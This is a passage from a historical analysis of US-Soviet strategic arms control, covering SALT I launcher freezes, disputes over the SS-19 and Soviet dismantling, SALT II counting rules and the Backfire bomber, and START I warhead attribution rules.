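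| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Total launchers | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The United States could exceed 656 submarine missile tubes, and the Soviet Union 740, only by dismantling one older launcher for each tube added. The United States could make up to 54 such exchanges and the Soviet Union up to 210, and these exchanges did not change either country's total number of launchers.

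The agreement forbids either side to start building fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but it gives no figure for ICBMs. The figure of 1,618 Soviet launchers was an American estimate that included silos under construction. Unlike the naval powers, the Soviet Union declared no total that it could have falsified.

The agreement did not cover bombers, mobile ICBMs, or the number and accuracy of warheads. These gaps help explain why Nixon accepted a 38% Soviet lead in launchers. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* attributes the decision to American advantages in technology and long-range bombers. American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of their targets, while the Pentagon thought Soviet ones could do no better than half a mile. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so halving the miss distance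 improves the chance of destroying a silo about as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union replied that neither side had any, so a freeze should not cover them. Six days before the signing, the American delegation dropped the proposal but stated that it would consider the deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. In 1979 the State Department still did not believe the Soviet Union had deployed any.

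### More warheads behind each launcher

According to White House notes of May 1972, the Minuteman III programme would increase the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without adding launchers. The 1,000 Minuteman silos would hold 550 missiles with three warheads each and 450 with one, a total of 2,100. Another 54 silos held Titan missiles with one warhead each. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) puts the whole American ICBM force at about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, when the deployment was complete.

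The change at sea was larger. A list of missiles in Hansard (1980) shows that the older Polaris missile could deliver its warheads to only one target, while its replacement, Poseidon, carried ten MIRVs. A submarine with 16 tubes that switched from Polaris to Poseidon could therefore attack 160 targets instead of 16, but still counted as 16 launchers.

The Soviet Union did the same a few years later. Its SS-11 carried one warhead, or a cluster aimed at a single target. The SS-17 carried up to four MIRVs, the SS-19 up to six and the much larger SS-18 up to ten. Replacing 100 single-warhead SS-11s with SS-19s could add 500 warheads.

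The Federation of American Scientists compiled the total number of strategic warheads on each side from the Defense Department's annual reports:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1974 | 7,650 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1976 | 8,900 | 3,500 |
| 1 January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| 1 January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

These totals probably include weapons on bombers, so dividing them by the launcher ceilings would overstate how many warheads each missile carried. They still show how little the freeze restrained either side. From mid-1972 to the start of 1979 the American total rose by 61% and the Soviet total doubled. Most of the American growth came before mid-1975 and nearly all the Soviet growth after.

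The Minuteman III and Poseidon programmes were already under way before the Interim Agreement, so it did not cause the American build-up. But it left both sides free to raise k, the capability of each counted unit, while it froze N, the number of units. A limit on MIRVs would have been harder to verify. When Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed five partial limits with other officials, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, representing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected them all as not adequately verifiable. The minutes, held by the National Security Archive, show that others considered the question still open.

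The lack of a limit on warheads soon worried the United States more than the Soviet Union, whose bigger missiles could carry more of them. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, new Soviet ICBMs permitted under SALT I combined high throw-weight with MIRVs and better accuracy, and became a threat to Minuteman. With ten warheads on each missile, 200 missiles could aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. The same attack would have taken 2,000 single-warhead missiles, more than the Soviet Union had silos for.

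### The undefined "heavy" missile

American negotiators had tried to limit the size of Soviet missiles indirectly. Article II of the agreement barred each side from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for newer heavy ones. It was aimed at the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile, but it did not define "heavy".

The Soviet delegation refused every definition of a heavy missile that contained a number. On the day of the signing, the American delegation therefore stated its own definition, which covered any ICBM "having a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service on either side. The largest light ICBM was the Soviet SS-11, at about 69 cubic metres. A telegram published by the Office of the Historian shows that the American delegation had the wording ready by 23 May.

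The two sides did agree that silo dimensions could not increase "significantly", which both delegations took to mean by more than 10 to 15%. On 23 May Brezhnev told Kissinger, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes." Kissinger answered, "It is more complicated than that," according to a transcript quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

Part of the complication was geometry. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter:

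new volume ÷ old volume = (1 + growth in diameter)² × (1 + growth in depth).

Increasing a silo's depth by 15% adds 15% to its volume. Increasing its diameter by 15% adds 32%, and increasing both adds 52%. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, held that the 15% limit applied to only one dimension or to the two increases combined, but the agreed wording did not say so.

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-19 in April 1973 and was deploying it in place of the SS-11 by early 1975. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gives the SS-19's volume as about 100 cubic metres, 45% more than the SS-11's. Yet American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown beyond the permitted 10 to 15%. A missile does not fill its silo, so designers could also use some of the space around it.

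The military difference was greater than the difference in volume, because the SS-19 could carry six independently targeted warheads and the SS-11 none. The SS-19's throw-weight was probably about 3,600 kg. The United States adopted that figure in 1979 for its own next light ICBM, under a draft rule that no new light missile could exceed the SS-19. American officials stressed that they had not presented it as the Soviet missile's actual throw-weight.

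The United States raised the SS-19 with the Soviet Union in early 1975. The Soviet side replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two governments had settled the matter in 1972. In *SALT Compliance*, the White House aide Connor (1976) relayed President Ford's approval of a Defense Department paper on the issue. The paper found no violation of Article II or of the silo rule, but it did find "utter disregard" for the American statement and suggested that the deployment was a circumvention. It warned that, on the Soviet reading, a new missile could be almost as large as the SS-9 and still count as light, which would make Article II meaningless.

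Critics saw the new Soviet missiles as evidence of bad faith. The Heritage Foundation argued that the missiles had violated the spirit of SALT I, and that legal details mattered less than what Soviet behaviour revealed about Soviet intentions. It conceded that this spirit was "American-defined" and that the missiles had kept to the letter of the agreement. Some members of Congress felt misled because Kissinger had described the silo rule to them in 1972 as a safeguard. Graybeal recalled being told that the SS-19 must at least violate the agreement "as presented to Congress".

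The charge is weak, because the Soviet Union never pretended to accept the American definition. Graybeal testified that it refused because it knew how big the SS-19 would be. The American team also expected larger missiles, partly because advisers from the two delegations had talked. In Graybeal's view, the silo rule kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, as negotiators could reasonably hope, but "no one should have dreamed" that it would stop the SS-19. Under the definitions used for the naval treaties, the SS-19 was a case of lawful avoidance.

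The United States could perhaps have insisted on a numerical definition of a heavy missile. But the Soviet Union would then have had to give up a missile it was already developing, or refuse to sign and keep adding silos. SALT II later defined heavy missiles by launch-weight and throw-weight. It also limited increases in a silo's volume to 32%, according to the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

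### The Standing Consultative Commission

Unlike the Washington treaty, the 1972 agreements created a forum for disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission. This joint American and Soviet body met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, and Graybeal was the first American commissioner. The commission had no power to rule against either side, but it could discuss "situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as suspected violations. This let a government ask about unusual activity without accusing the other of a violation.

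The State Department's July 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reprinted, covers eight questions from the United States, including one about the SS-19, and six from the Soviet Union.

One of the earliest compliance questions arose in 1973, when American intelligence saw the Soviet Union digging silos of an unfamiliar design in its missile fields. If they were for ICBMs, they broke the freeze. Nixon raised them with Brezhnev that June, and the Soviet Union replied that they were underground launch-control posts. The Defense Department accepted that this was their probable purpose but worried that there could eventually be about 150, all convertible to launchers. Converting them all would have added 9% to the Soviet ICBM force. The United States closed the discussion in early 1977, after further intelligence supported the Soviet explanation.

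### Late dismantling

The exchange of old launchers for submarine tubes caused the clearest breach. Once the Soviet Union had 740 tubes, it had to dismantle one older launcher for each additional tube, starting when the submarine carrying the new tubes began sea trials and finishing within four months. Under procedures the commission completed in 1974, crews also had to remove the dismantled equipment from the site and leave each silo hole open for six months before filling it.

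At first the Soviet count was more accurate than the American one. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to report six tubes above 740, but the Soviets reported 23. American analysts checked their evidence and concluded that the Soviet figure was right.

By about 1 March 1976 the Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 launchers, but the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) found that it had finished only eight. Before the United States could complain, the Soviet side admitted that 41 were late. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more submarines with replacement launch tubes on sea trials until it had. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises.

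On 1 June the Soviet Union declared all 51 launchers dismantled in accordance with the procedures. In late October, when 67 were due to be dismantled, the CIA could confirm that at least 39 fully met the rules. Crews had essentially finished dismantling another 20 but had left equipment at the sites. The June declaration was therefore probably inaccurate in its details, unless the satellite evidence was incomplete. American officials found no sign that the Soviet Union ever had more usable launchers than the agreement allowed. Graybeal nevertheless called the missed deadline a clear violation of the commission's procedures, and the only one he knew of.

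### Shelters and abandoned silos

The Soviet Union's most substantial complaint concerned the prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet that the United States placed over Minuteman silos from 1973 while crews strengthened and modernised the silos. Between four and twelve shelters were in use at a time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment. The United States answered that the shelters protected the work, which included curing concrete and welding, from bad weather.

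The explanation was plausible, but the shelters blocked the view of satellites whatever their purpose. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviet Union said they still obstructed its view, and in November 1978 added that they made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the MIRVed Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. Graybeal thought they were the only legitimate concern the Soviet side had raised.

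The Soviet Union also asked about 177 launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had shut down by the end of 1966. It argued that the United States had not dismantled them thoroughly enough to prevent their reuse. The United States replied that the launchers predated the agreement and supplied details of their condition. More than 85% no longer belonged to the government or were leased out, and one in Idaho was used to store pesticides. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, admitted to the senators that some were still substantially intact, and said Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys".

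The State Department report describes the other nine questions as follows:

| Raised by | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Growing concealment of Soviet weapons programmes in 1974 | The United States found in early 1975 that the practice was no longer spreading |
| United States | Possible use of an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles | The Soviet Union denied a breach, and the activity stopped |
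| United States | Incomplete dismantling of test launchers for missile defence | The United States asked for accurate reports in future |
| United States | A new missile-defence radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | Both sides recognised Kamchatka as a test range |
| United States | A net over a test silo in 1977 | The Soviet Union said the agreement did not apply, but removed the net |
| Soviet Union | A radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | The United States explained its purpose and believed this had settled the matter |
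| Soviet Union | Dismantling of a missile-defence site in Montana | The United States showed photographs from before and after |
| Soviet Union | New early-warning radars | The United States supplied technical data, and the Soviet Union took note |
| Soviet Union | Press reports about the commission's private talks | The Soviet Union did not formally raise the matter again after March 1978 |

### The critics' case

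The Heritage Foundation was not satisfied with these outcomes. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had run more than a dozen tests with the air-defence radar before the American complaint, enough to collect the data it wanted. On this view, a practice may stop after a protest because it has already served its purpose. The foundation also objected to a clause that exempted "current construction" practices from the ban on concealment, because the Soviet Union used it to defend the covers in its submarine yards. The Soviet side answered that American yards used covers too.

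Another complaint concerned when a submarine begins to count toward the limit. The Heritage Foundation cited intelligence sources who put 64 modern Soviet missile submarines at sea, two above the limit. The Carter administration replied that the extra boats had not yet begun sea trials. In a companion paper, *SALT I Revisited*, the foundation objected that officials were defending SALT II with the same arguments they had used for SALT I.

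The critics were right that the agreement let the Soviet threat to Minuteman grow, but most of that growth came from MIRVs and larger missiles that the text allowed, so stricter policing would not have prevented it. Some accusations were also exaggerated. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had repeatedly and flagrantly violated its treaties, but Graybeal told the senators that Laird had stretched the facts.

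The commission's secrecy encouraged frank discussion but made such charges difficult to answer. Senator Edmund Muskie observed that the public is more likely to believe a specific accusation than a general assurance. In September 1979 the rules for dismantling a launcher were still secret, at the Soviet Union's request.

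## SALT II: rules by missile type and the Backfire bomber

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, still counted launchers, but it added bombers to the total and set separate ceilings for missiles with MIRVs. SALT I had not limited bombers or MIRVs. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on two of the treaty's limits, 2,400 and 1,320, at Vladivostok in November 1974.

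The Soviet Union had declared no total in 1972. This time both governments signed statements of what they held, which appear with the treaty's text in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Added up, the statements give these totals:

| What counts | Limit | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 during 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
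| MIRV launchers plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers for ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers to reach the limit of 2,250, and the United States 33. A bomber with cruise missiles counted once toward the limit of 1,320, as did a missile with MIRVs, although a B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles.

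### Counting by type

Warheads inside a silo were out of sight, but on a test flight radars could follow them as they separated, and listening posts could pick up telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground. The negotiators therefore let a missile's test record decide how to count every missile of its kind. This type rule worked in three steps:

1. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead.
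2. If a launcher held or fired a MIRVed missile, it counted as a MIRV launcher.
3. Every other launcher of the same type then counted as a MIRV launcher too, apart from those that served only for testing and training.

The Soviet Union had flown the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with both single warheads and MIRVs. A silo holding a single-warhead SS-18 therefore counted toward the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, just as one holding a ten-warhead SS-18 did. The Defense Department's *SALT II*, an official history, explains that American officials feared the Soviet Union could quickly exceed the limits if it were allowed to declare such missiles as single-warhead and later fit the MIRVs it had already tested.

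Any silo built or converted for MIRVed missiles after the treaty took effect also had to look different from a silo for single-warhead missiles. Submarines had to meet the same requirement, but programmes already under way were exempt.

SALT II also limited k, the capability of each counted unit. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. A missile on a test flight could not even simulate releasing more warheads than its maximum, because the manoeuvres alone would be useful practice. A MIRVed ICBM also could not carry warheads lighter than the lightest it had already flown with, which made it harder to fit extra ones.

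Some of these ceilings left room to add warheads. The ceiling for Minuteman III was seven, so the United States separately promised to keep that missile at three. The only limit for submarine missiles was 14, the most that any had carried in a test, so the Soviet SS-N-18, which had been tested with seven, could legally have carried twice as many.

The negotiators doubted that a rule based on appearance would work for the Soviet SS-16 ICBM. It seemed to share several components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit. According to a US government account of the negotiations, also titled *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, it would have been very hard to tell which of the two the Soviet Union had deployed. The treaty banned the SS-16 altogether.

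### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule could count a missile as MIRVed when everyone knew it was not. A US intelligence estimate in the document archive The Black Vault put 120 SS-11 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, in October 1972. The SS-11 had no MIRVs, but the Soviet Union later placed SS-19s at the same fields, in silos that looked much like those of the remaining SS-11s.

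Soviet negotiators at first resisted counting every ICBM launcher in the two fields toward the MIRV limits. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, addressed to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, reports that they would count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher as MIRVed but wanted the two fields treated as a special case. They gave way in the final treaty, which counted all the ICBM launchers in both fields.

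This was a deliberate overcount. Its size depended on how many SS-11s remained, but 120 launchers would have taken up nearly 15% of the 820 places for MIRVed ICBMs. In exchange, nobody had to work out which silo held which missile, and secretly replacing an SS-11 with an SS-19 at either field would not have changed the count. But the Soviet Union no longer had any reason under the treaty to keep single-warhead missiles there.

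The closest American case was the single-warhead Minuteman II, which sat in silos similar to those of the Minuteman III. According to the Defense Department's history, American officials worked to stop a verification rule from counting the Minuteman II as MIRVed. Such a rule would have made all 1,000 Minuteman missiles count as MIRVed, 180 more than the final treaty allowed. The officials most feared having to give up some of the Minuteman IIIs. They avoided this, and the American declaration of June 1979 lists only 550 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs.

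The United States accepted an overcount of its bombers. The treaty covered weapons in storage, so the count of 573 American heavy bombers included retired B-52s. But the treaty exempted the 177 abandoned Atlas and Titan I launchers that the Soviet Union had complained about under SALT I.

### Differences that a satellite could see

Aircraft were harder to classify than silos because the same basic design can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. The treaty counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These are visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a mission such as dropping bombs or launching long-range cruise missiles. Removing the bomb bay would presumably qualify. The other side had to be able to verify the differences by national technical means.

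The rule applied most directly to 31 Soviet tankers built on the airframe of the Myasishchev bomber, known in the West as the Bison. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to build in differences showing that the tankers could not act as heavy bombers.

The negotiators made an exception for the Tu-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 heavy bomber. They declared it a different type without requiring it to show any functional difference, and added that this set no precedent.

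SALT II used a weaker test to distinguish existing heavy bombers with cruise missiles from those without. Any externally observable difference was enough, even if it did not affect what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs a curved fairing at the front of the wing root so that satellites could identify them.

Similar aircraft could therefore count in three ways. A B-52 with cruise missiles counted toward both the 2,250 and 1,320 limits, an ordinary B-52 counted only toward the 2,250 limit, and a suitably altered Bison tanker counted toward neither. The treaty did not specify how long reversing an alteration had to take, so a tanker that a workshop could turn back into a bomber in a few weeks might still have been exempt.

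### How far the Backfire could fly

Observable differences could not settle the dispute over the Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, because the two sides disagreed about the whole type. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a case study for a State Department seminar, traces the dispute from the first sighting of a prototype in July 1970. The Backfire was a swing-wing bomber of about 270,000 pounds, more than twice the weight of the American FB-111 and nearly two-thirds that of the planned B-1. The Soviet Union divided its Backfires about equally between its long-range air force and its navy.

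Early American analysis gave the Backfire a maximum range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (about 8,800 to 9,600 km) at subsonic speed, though the first version fell short of this. The Central Intelligence Agency's estimate was much lower than the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency's, and the government then ordered further studies from aircraft companies and military laboratories. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) reports that recent estimates ran from 3,500 to 6,000 miles (about 5,600 to 9,700 km) and that new evidence increasingly supported the higher figure.

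Part of the spread came from assumptions about the flight. A bomber burns more fuel at low altitude, where it is harder to detect, and a heavier bomb load shortens its range.

SALT II based its definition of an ICBM on the shortest distance between the north-western Soviet Union and the north-eastern continental United States, which is 5,500 km. A bomber would need a range of at least 11,000 km to cross that distance and return. Every estimate above was long enough for a one-way flight but too short for a round trip, so the crew would have had to land somewhere other than home. A real mission would need more range, since airfields and targets lie some way behind the borders. With a range of 5,600 km, a Backfire could barely have reached Maine, while with 9,700 km it could have attacked much of the country.

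The company studies similarly found that the Backfire had a marginal ability to fly a one-way, high-altitude mission over the United States without refuelling and land in a third country.

Mid-air refuelling could make a return flight possible, and the Backfire had a refuelling probe on its nose. The Heritage Foundation counted 45 to 50 Bisons already converted to tankers and cited reports of a new tanker based on the Il-76 transport. It argued that enough tankers would make any dispute over range irrelevant. But American officials did not want to discuss refuelling, because their own bombers depended on it and they wanted to keep American tankers out of SALT. The delegation's first estimates therefore covered only flights without refuelling.

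### Why it stayed outside the total

The Vladivostok accord of 1974 did not mention the Backfire. Kissinger told journalists immediately afterwards that neither it nor the FB-111 would count as a heavy bomber. After objections from critics in Washington led by Senator Henry Jackson, he let the American delegation ask to include the Backfire. The Soviet draft treaty of February 1975 left the bomber out, and the American draft of March included it.

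An options paper from the Ford administration, held by the Ford Library, set out five choices:

- postpone the question;
- restrict how the Soviet Union based and equipped the bomber, without limiting its number;
- cap it outside the 2,400;
- count it within the 2,400;
- exclude it in return for a freeze on Soviet heavy missiles.

According to the paper, a treaty that counted the Backfire would probably be ratified with little trouble, but one that left it out would be "particularly divisive". In January 1976 Kissinger offered Brezhnev two compromises, either to exempt the 120 aircraft already built and count all later ones, or to cap the force at 275 until 1982. Brezhnev replied that the Backfire was not a strategic bomber.

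American officials gradually gave up trying to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber, partly because the Soviet Union already had more than 2,400 counted weapons and would have had to scrap another missile or bomber for each Backfire. Brezhnev had also given his word to two American administrations that the aircraft was not a heavy bomber.

Counting the Backfire would also have invited awkward comparisons with American aircraft. The FB-111 performed similarly, and some American aircraft based in Europe could reach Soviet territory. At the start of the talks, the Soviet Union had wanted to count any weapon that could hit the other side's homeland, which would have included those aircraft. Each government preferred a definition that exempted its own medium bombers. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, cared much more about protecting the American cruise missile programme than about limiting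 the Backfire.

The two governments settled on a written Soviet assurance. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union did not intend to give it intercontinental range, "including by in-flight refueling". The statement also committed the Soviet Union not to increase the production rate but did not specify the rate. When Carter asked for confirmation that it was 30 a year, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer. The argument continued until the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the figure aloud. At that rate the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty expired at the end of 1985.

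### The argument in the Senate

Critics in the Senate thought the assurance was worthless at best, because the Soviet Union had promised not to give the Backfire an ability that, by American estimates, it already had. A draft report by the Senate Armed Services Committee called the statement false for this reason and estimated that a fleet of nearly 400 Backfires could add a third to the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver.

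The critics also pointed to the document's weak legal form. Senators received an English text without a Russian signature. Carter had told the Soviets that a significant increase in the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurance, but they replied that American interpretations did not bind them. The American definition of a heavy missile had also failed to bind them in 1972. Senator Carl Levin, who favoured the treaty, wondered whether the United States would abandon it if 31 or 32 aircraft left the factory in one year.

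Defenders replied that the number of Backfires mattered less than what the Soviet Union would do with them. The bomber was excellent for attacking ships and targets in Europe, and a one-way flight to America would have wasted it. Soviet ICBMs could already destroy American targets much faster. According to Croker, some Pentagon officials called the Backfire "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". The cap on production also had some value, and the United States kept the right to build a comparable aircraft.

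The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, agreed that the Backfire's main missions were in Europe and at sea, but they still wanted to count it because it could reach the United States. Their position was more consistent with the rest of the treaty, which counted even a single-warhead SS-18 according to the most warheads its type had carried in tests, regardless of what the Soviets intended. Those who defended leaving the Backfire out had the better military argument, since a few hundred marginal bombers would have mattered little beside thousands of missile warheads. It would also have been hard to count the Backfire by capability and leave out the FB-111.

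As a compromise, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended in November 1979 that the treaty take effect only if the Soviet Union explicitly agreed that Brezhnev's assurances were legally binding. The committee had rejected a proposal to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as half of one.

### What made a missile new

To slow the arrival of missiles like the SS-19, SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light and carry at most ten warheads.

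This required a definition of "new". An ICBM counted as a new type if it differed from every type tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

- the number of stages;
- the use of solid or liquid fuel in any stage;
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%.

The 5% limit applied to both increases and decreases, but a missile could become more than 5% lighter by carrying fewer warheads or decoys, with a matching reduction in fuel. The dimensions and weights of the one permitted new type also could not change by more than 5% after its 25th launch, or after its last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

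Under another rule, if an existing missile type carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half the missile's throw-weight. A missile that could lift 1,000 kg but carried only a 400 kg warhead might have room for a second, which its owner could add later. A 600 kg warhead would leave no room for another of the same size.

### The SS-25 and the SS-13

The Soviet Union used its one permitted new type for the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads. In February 1983 it began to test another missile, the single-warhead SS-25, which a large truck could carry and launch. The treaty's temporary ban on mobile ICBMs was not an obstacle, because it would have ended in 1981. The United States said the SS-25 was a forbidden second new type, while the Soviet Union said it was a modernised SS-13, an ICBM from the 1960s. The Soviet Union called the SS-13 the RS-12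 and the SS-25 the RS-12M.

Both missiles had three solid-fuel stages, so the dispute was mainly about throw-weight. President Reagan called the SS-25 a probable violation in a report to Congress in January 1984, but acknowledged that the evidence was somewhat ambiguous. A year later the administration dropped the word "probable". The Soviet Union insisted that the increase was within 5% and that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13.

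The United States also argued that even if the SS-25 was a version of an old type, it broke the rule about heavy single warheads. The 1984 report stated that the warhead weighed less than half the throw-weight in the one test for which the United States had data. The Soviet Union denied both charges.

A 5% tolerance is hard to enforce when the two sides haven't agreed on the starting value. The data they exchanged in 1979 listed numbers of launchers and bombers but not missile weights, so American analysts had to estimate the SS-13's throw-weight from old tests. If an old missile's true throw-weight was 1,000 kg, its successor could have up to 1,050 kg. An analyst whose estimate might be off by 10% in either direction would place the old figure between 900 and 1,100 kg, and the limit between 945 and 1,155 kg. A successor of 1,100 kg would be 16% over the lowest of those limits but within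 the highest. The analyst would also be unsure of the successor's throw-weight.

The missing baseline also makes the case hard to classify. If the Soviet figures were right, deploying the SS-25 was lawful avoidance, since the Soviet Union gained a modern mobile missile without using its allowance. If Soviet officials knew that the SS-13's throw-weight was lower than they said, they made a false declaration.

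### Encrypted test data

The best evidence about throw-weight came from missile-test telemetry, much of which the Soviet Union encrypted. SALT II let each side transmit test data however it liked, including in encrypted form, but prohibited deliberately denying the other side data when doing so "impedes" verification of the treaty. The text did not list which measurements had to stay readable.

Reagan's 1984 report charged that Soviet encryption exceeded what the treaty allowed and cited the SS-25 as an example. Soviet officials denied withholding anything necessary and asked which data the United States needed. American officials refused to say, because a list would have revealed what data their listening posts could pick up and how they used it. As a result, neither side could show which encryption the treaty permitted.

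The United States had also lost its monitoring stations in Iran in the 1979 revolution. In hearings printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, explained that he had withheld support for the treaty until experts could brief him on this loss. They convinced him that the Soviet Union could not hide any violation large enough to affect the strategic balance. That standard was sensible for the treaty as a whole, but it gave little assurance that the United States could detect a difference of a few per cent in one missile's throw-weight.

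### The unratified treaty

SALT II never entered into force. Carter sent it to the Senate on 22 June 1979, but on 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its debate. Both governments then said they would observe the treaty as long as the other did. Reagan, who had opposed it as a candidate, continued this policy in May 1982.

Reagan accused the Soviet Union in 1984 and 1985 of breaking its commitment, but he kept to the limits. The treaty would have expired under its terms on 31 December 1985. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would in future base its forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". He added that he did not expect American forces to grow appreciably in number, and that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

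The first limit to be exceeded was the combined ceiling of 1,320 on MIRV launchers and bombers with cruise missiles. A country with the full 1,200 MIRV launchers could have 120 such bombers, and had to give up a launcher for each additional bomber. On 28 November 1986 the US Air Force put its 131st cruise-missile B-52 into service without retiring anything in exchange, which took the American total to 1,321. The United States could have stayed within the limit by dismantling one older Poseidon submarine, which had 16 tubes.

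## START and New START: warheads assigned by rule

Under SALT II, the B-52 that put the United States over a ceiling in 1986 counted as one unit, and so did a missile with ten warheads. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, also limited the number of warheads. Each side could keep 1,600 deployed ballistic missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. Missiles could carry at most 4,900 of those warheads in total, with no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs and 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, and their combined throw-weight could not exceed 3,600 metric tons. Both countries had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to make the cuts.

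START I counted warheads toward its limit of 6,000 using attribution rules, which assigned each type of missile or bomber a fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. Each side counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers, treated every silo and tube in service as full, and multiplied by the number assigned to each type. Inspectors checked only that the missiles they looked at carried no more than that number. The rules were strict on missiles and lenient on bombers.

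### Missiles under START I

For missile types already in service, the two governments recorded in an agreed database how many warheads each missile would count as carrying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), this was usually the largest number the owner had tested on that type. The Trident II submarine missile, for example, counted as eight warheads. SALT II had used test records in a similar way.

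A missile introduced later would count at the most warheads tested on it. A manoeuvre to aim a warhead counted as a release even if nothing left the missile. Article III of the treaty, in the State Department's text, also set a minimum for most new types:

minimum count = the largest whole number below (0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested).

Suppose a state tested a new missile that could lift 2,000 kg with only three 150 kg warheads. The formula gives 5.3, so each missile would count as five warheads. Without the minimum, the state could have declared three warheads per missile and kept room on each for several more.

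A state could also lower the number assigned to an existing missile type by removing warheads, which was called downloading. Each side could take up to 1,250 warheads off its count this way, under conditions that made it harder to put them back. All missiles of one type at an ICBM base had to carry the same number of warheads, as did all missiles of one type on submarines based on the same ocean. If a state removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one.

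### The discount for bombers

Article III assigned bombers far fewer warheads than they could carry:

| Heavy bomber | Warheads counted | Weapons it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range nuclear ALCMs, up to 150 aircraft | 10 | up to 20 |
| Soviet, with long-range nuclear ALCMs, up to 180 aircraft | 8 | up to 16 |
| Any further bomber with these missiles | as many as it is equipped for | the same |
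| Bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles | 1 | 16 or more |

A cruise missile counted as "long-range" if it could fly more than 600 km. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, defined a heavy bomber as one that carried such missiles or could fly more than 8,000 km without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kg of weapons. SALT II had no such figure, which was one reason the two sides argued for years about the Backfire.

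As an example, take an imaginary American force of 210 B-52s, of which 170 carry cruise missiles and 40 carry only bombs and short-range missiles:

| Group | Counted | Carried |
|---|---|---|
| First 150 with cruise missiles | 150 × 10 = 1,500 | 150 × 20 = 3,000 |
| Next 20 with cruise missiles | 20 × 20 = 400 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| 40 without cruise missiles | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 16 = 640 |
| Total | 1,940 | 4,040 |

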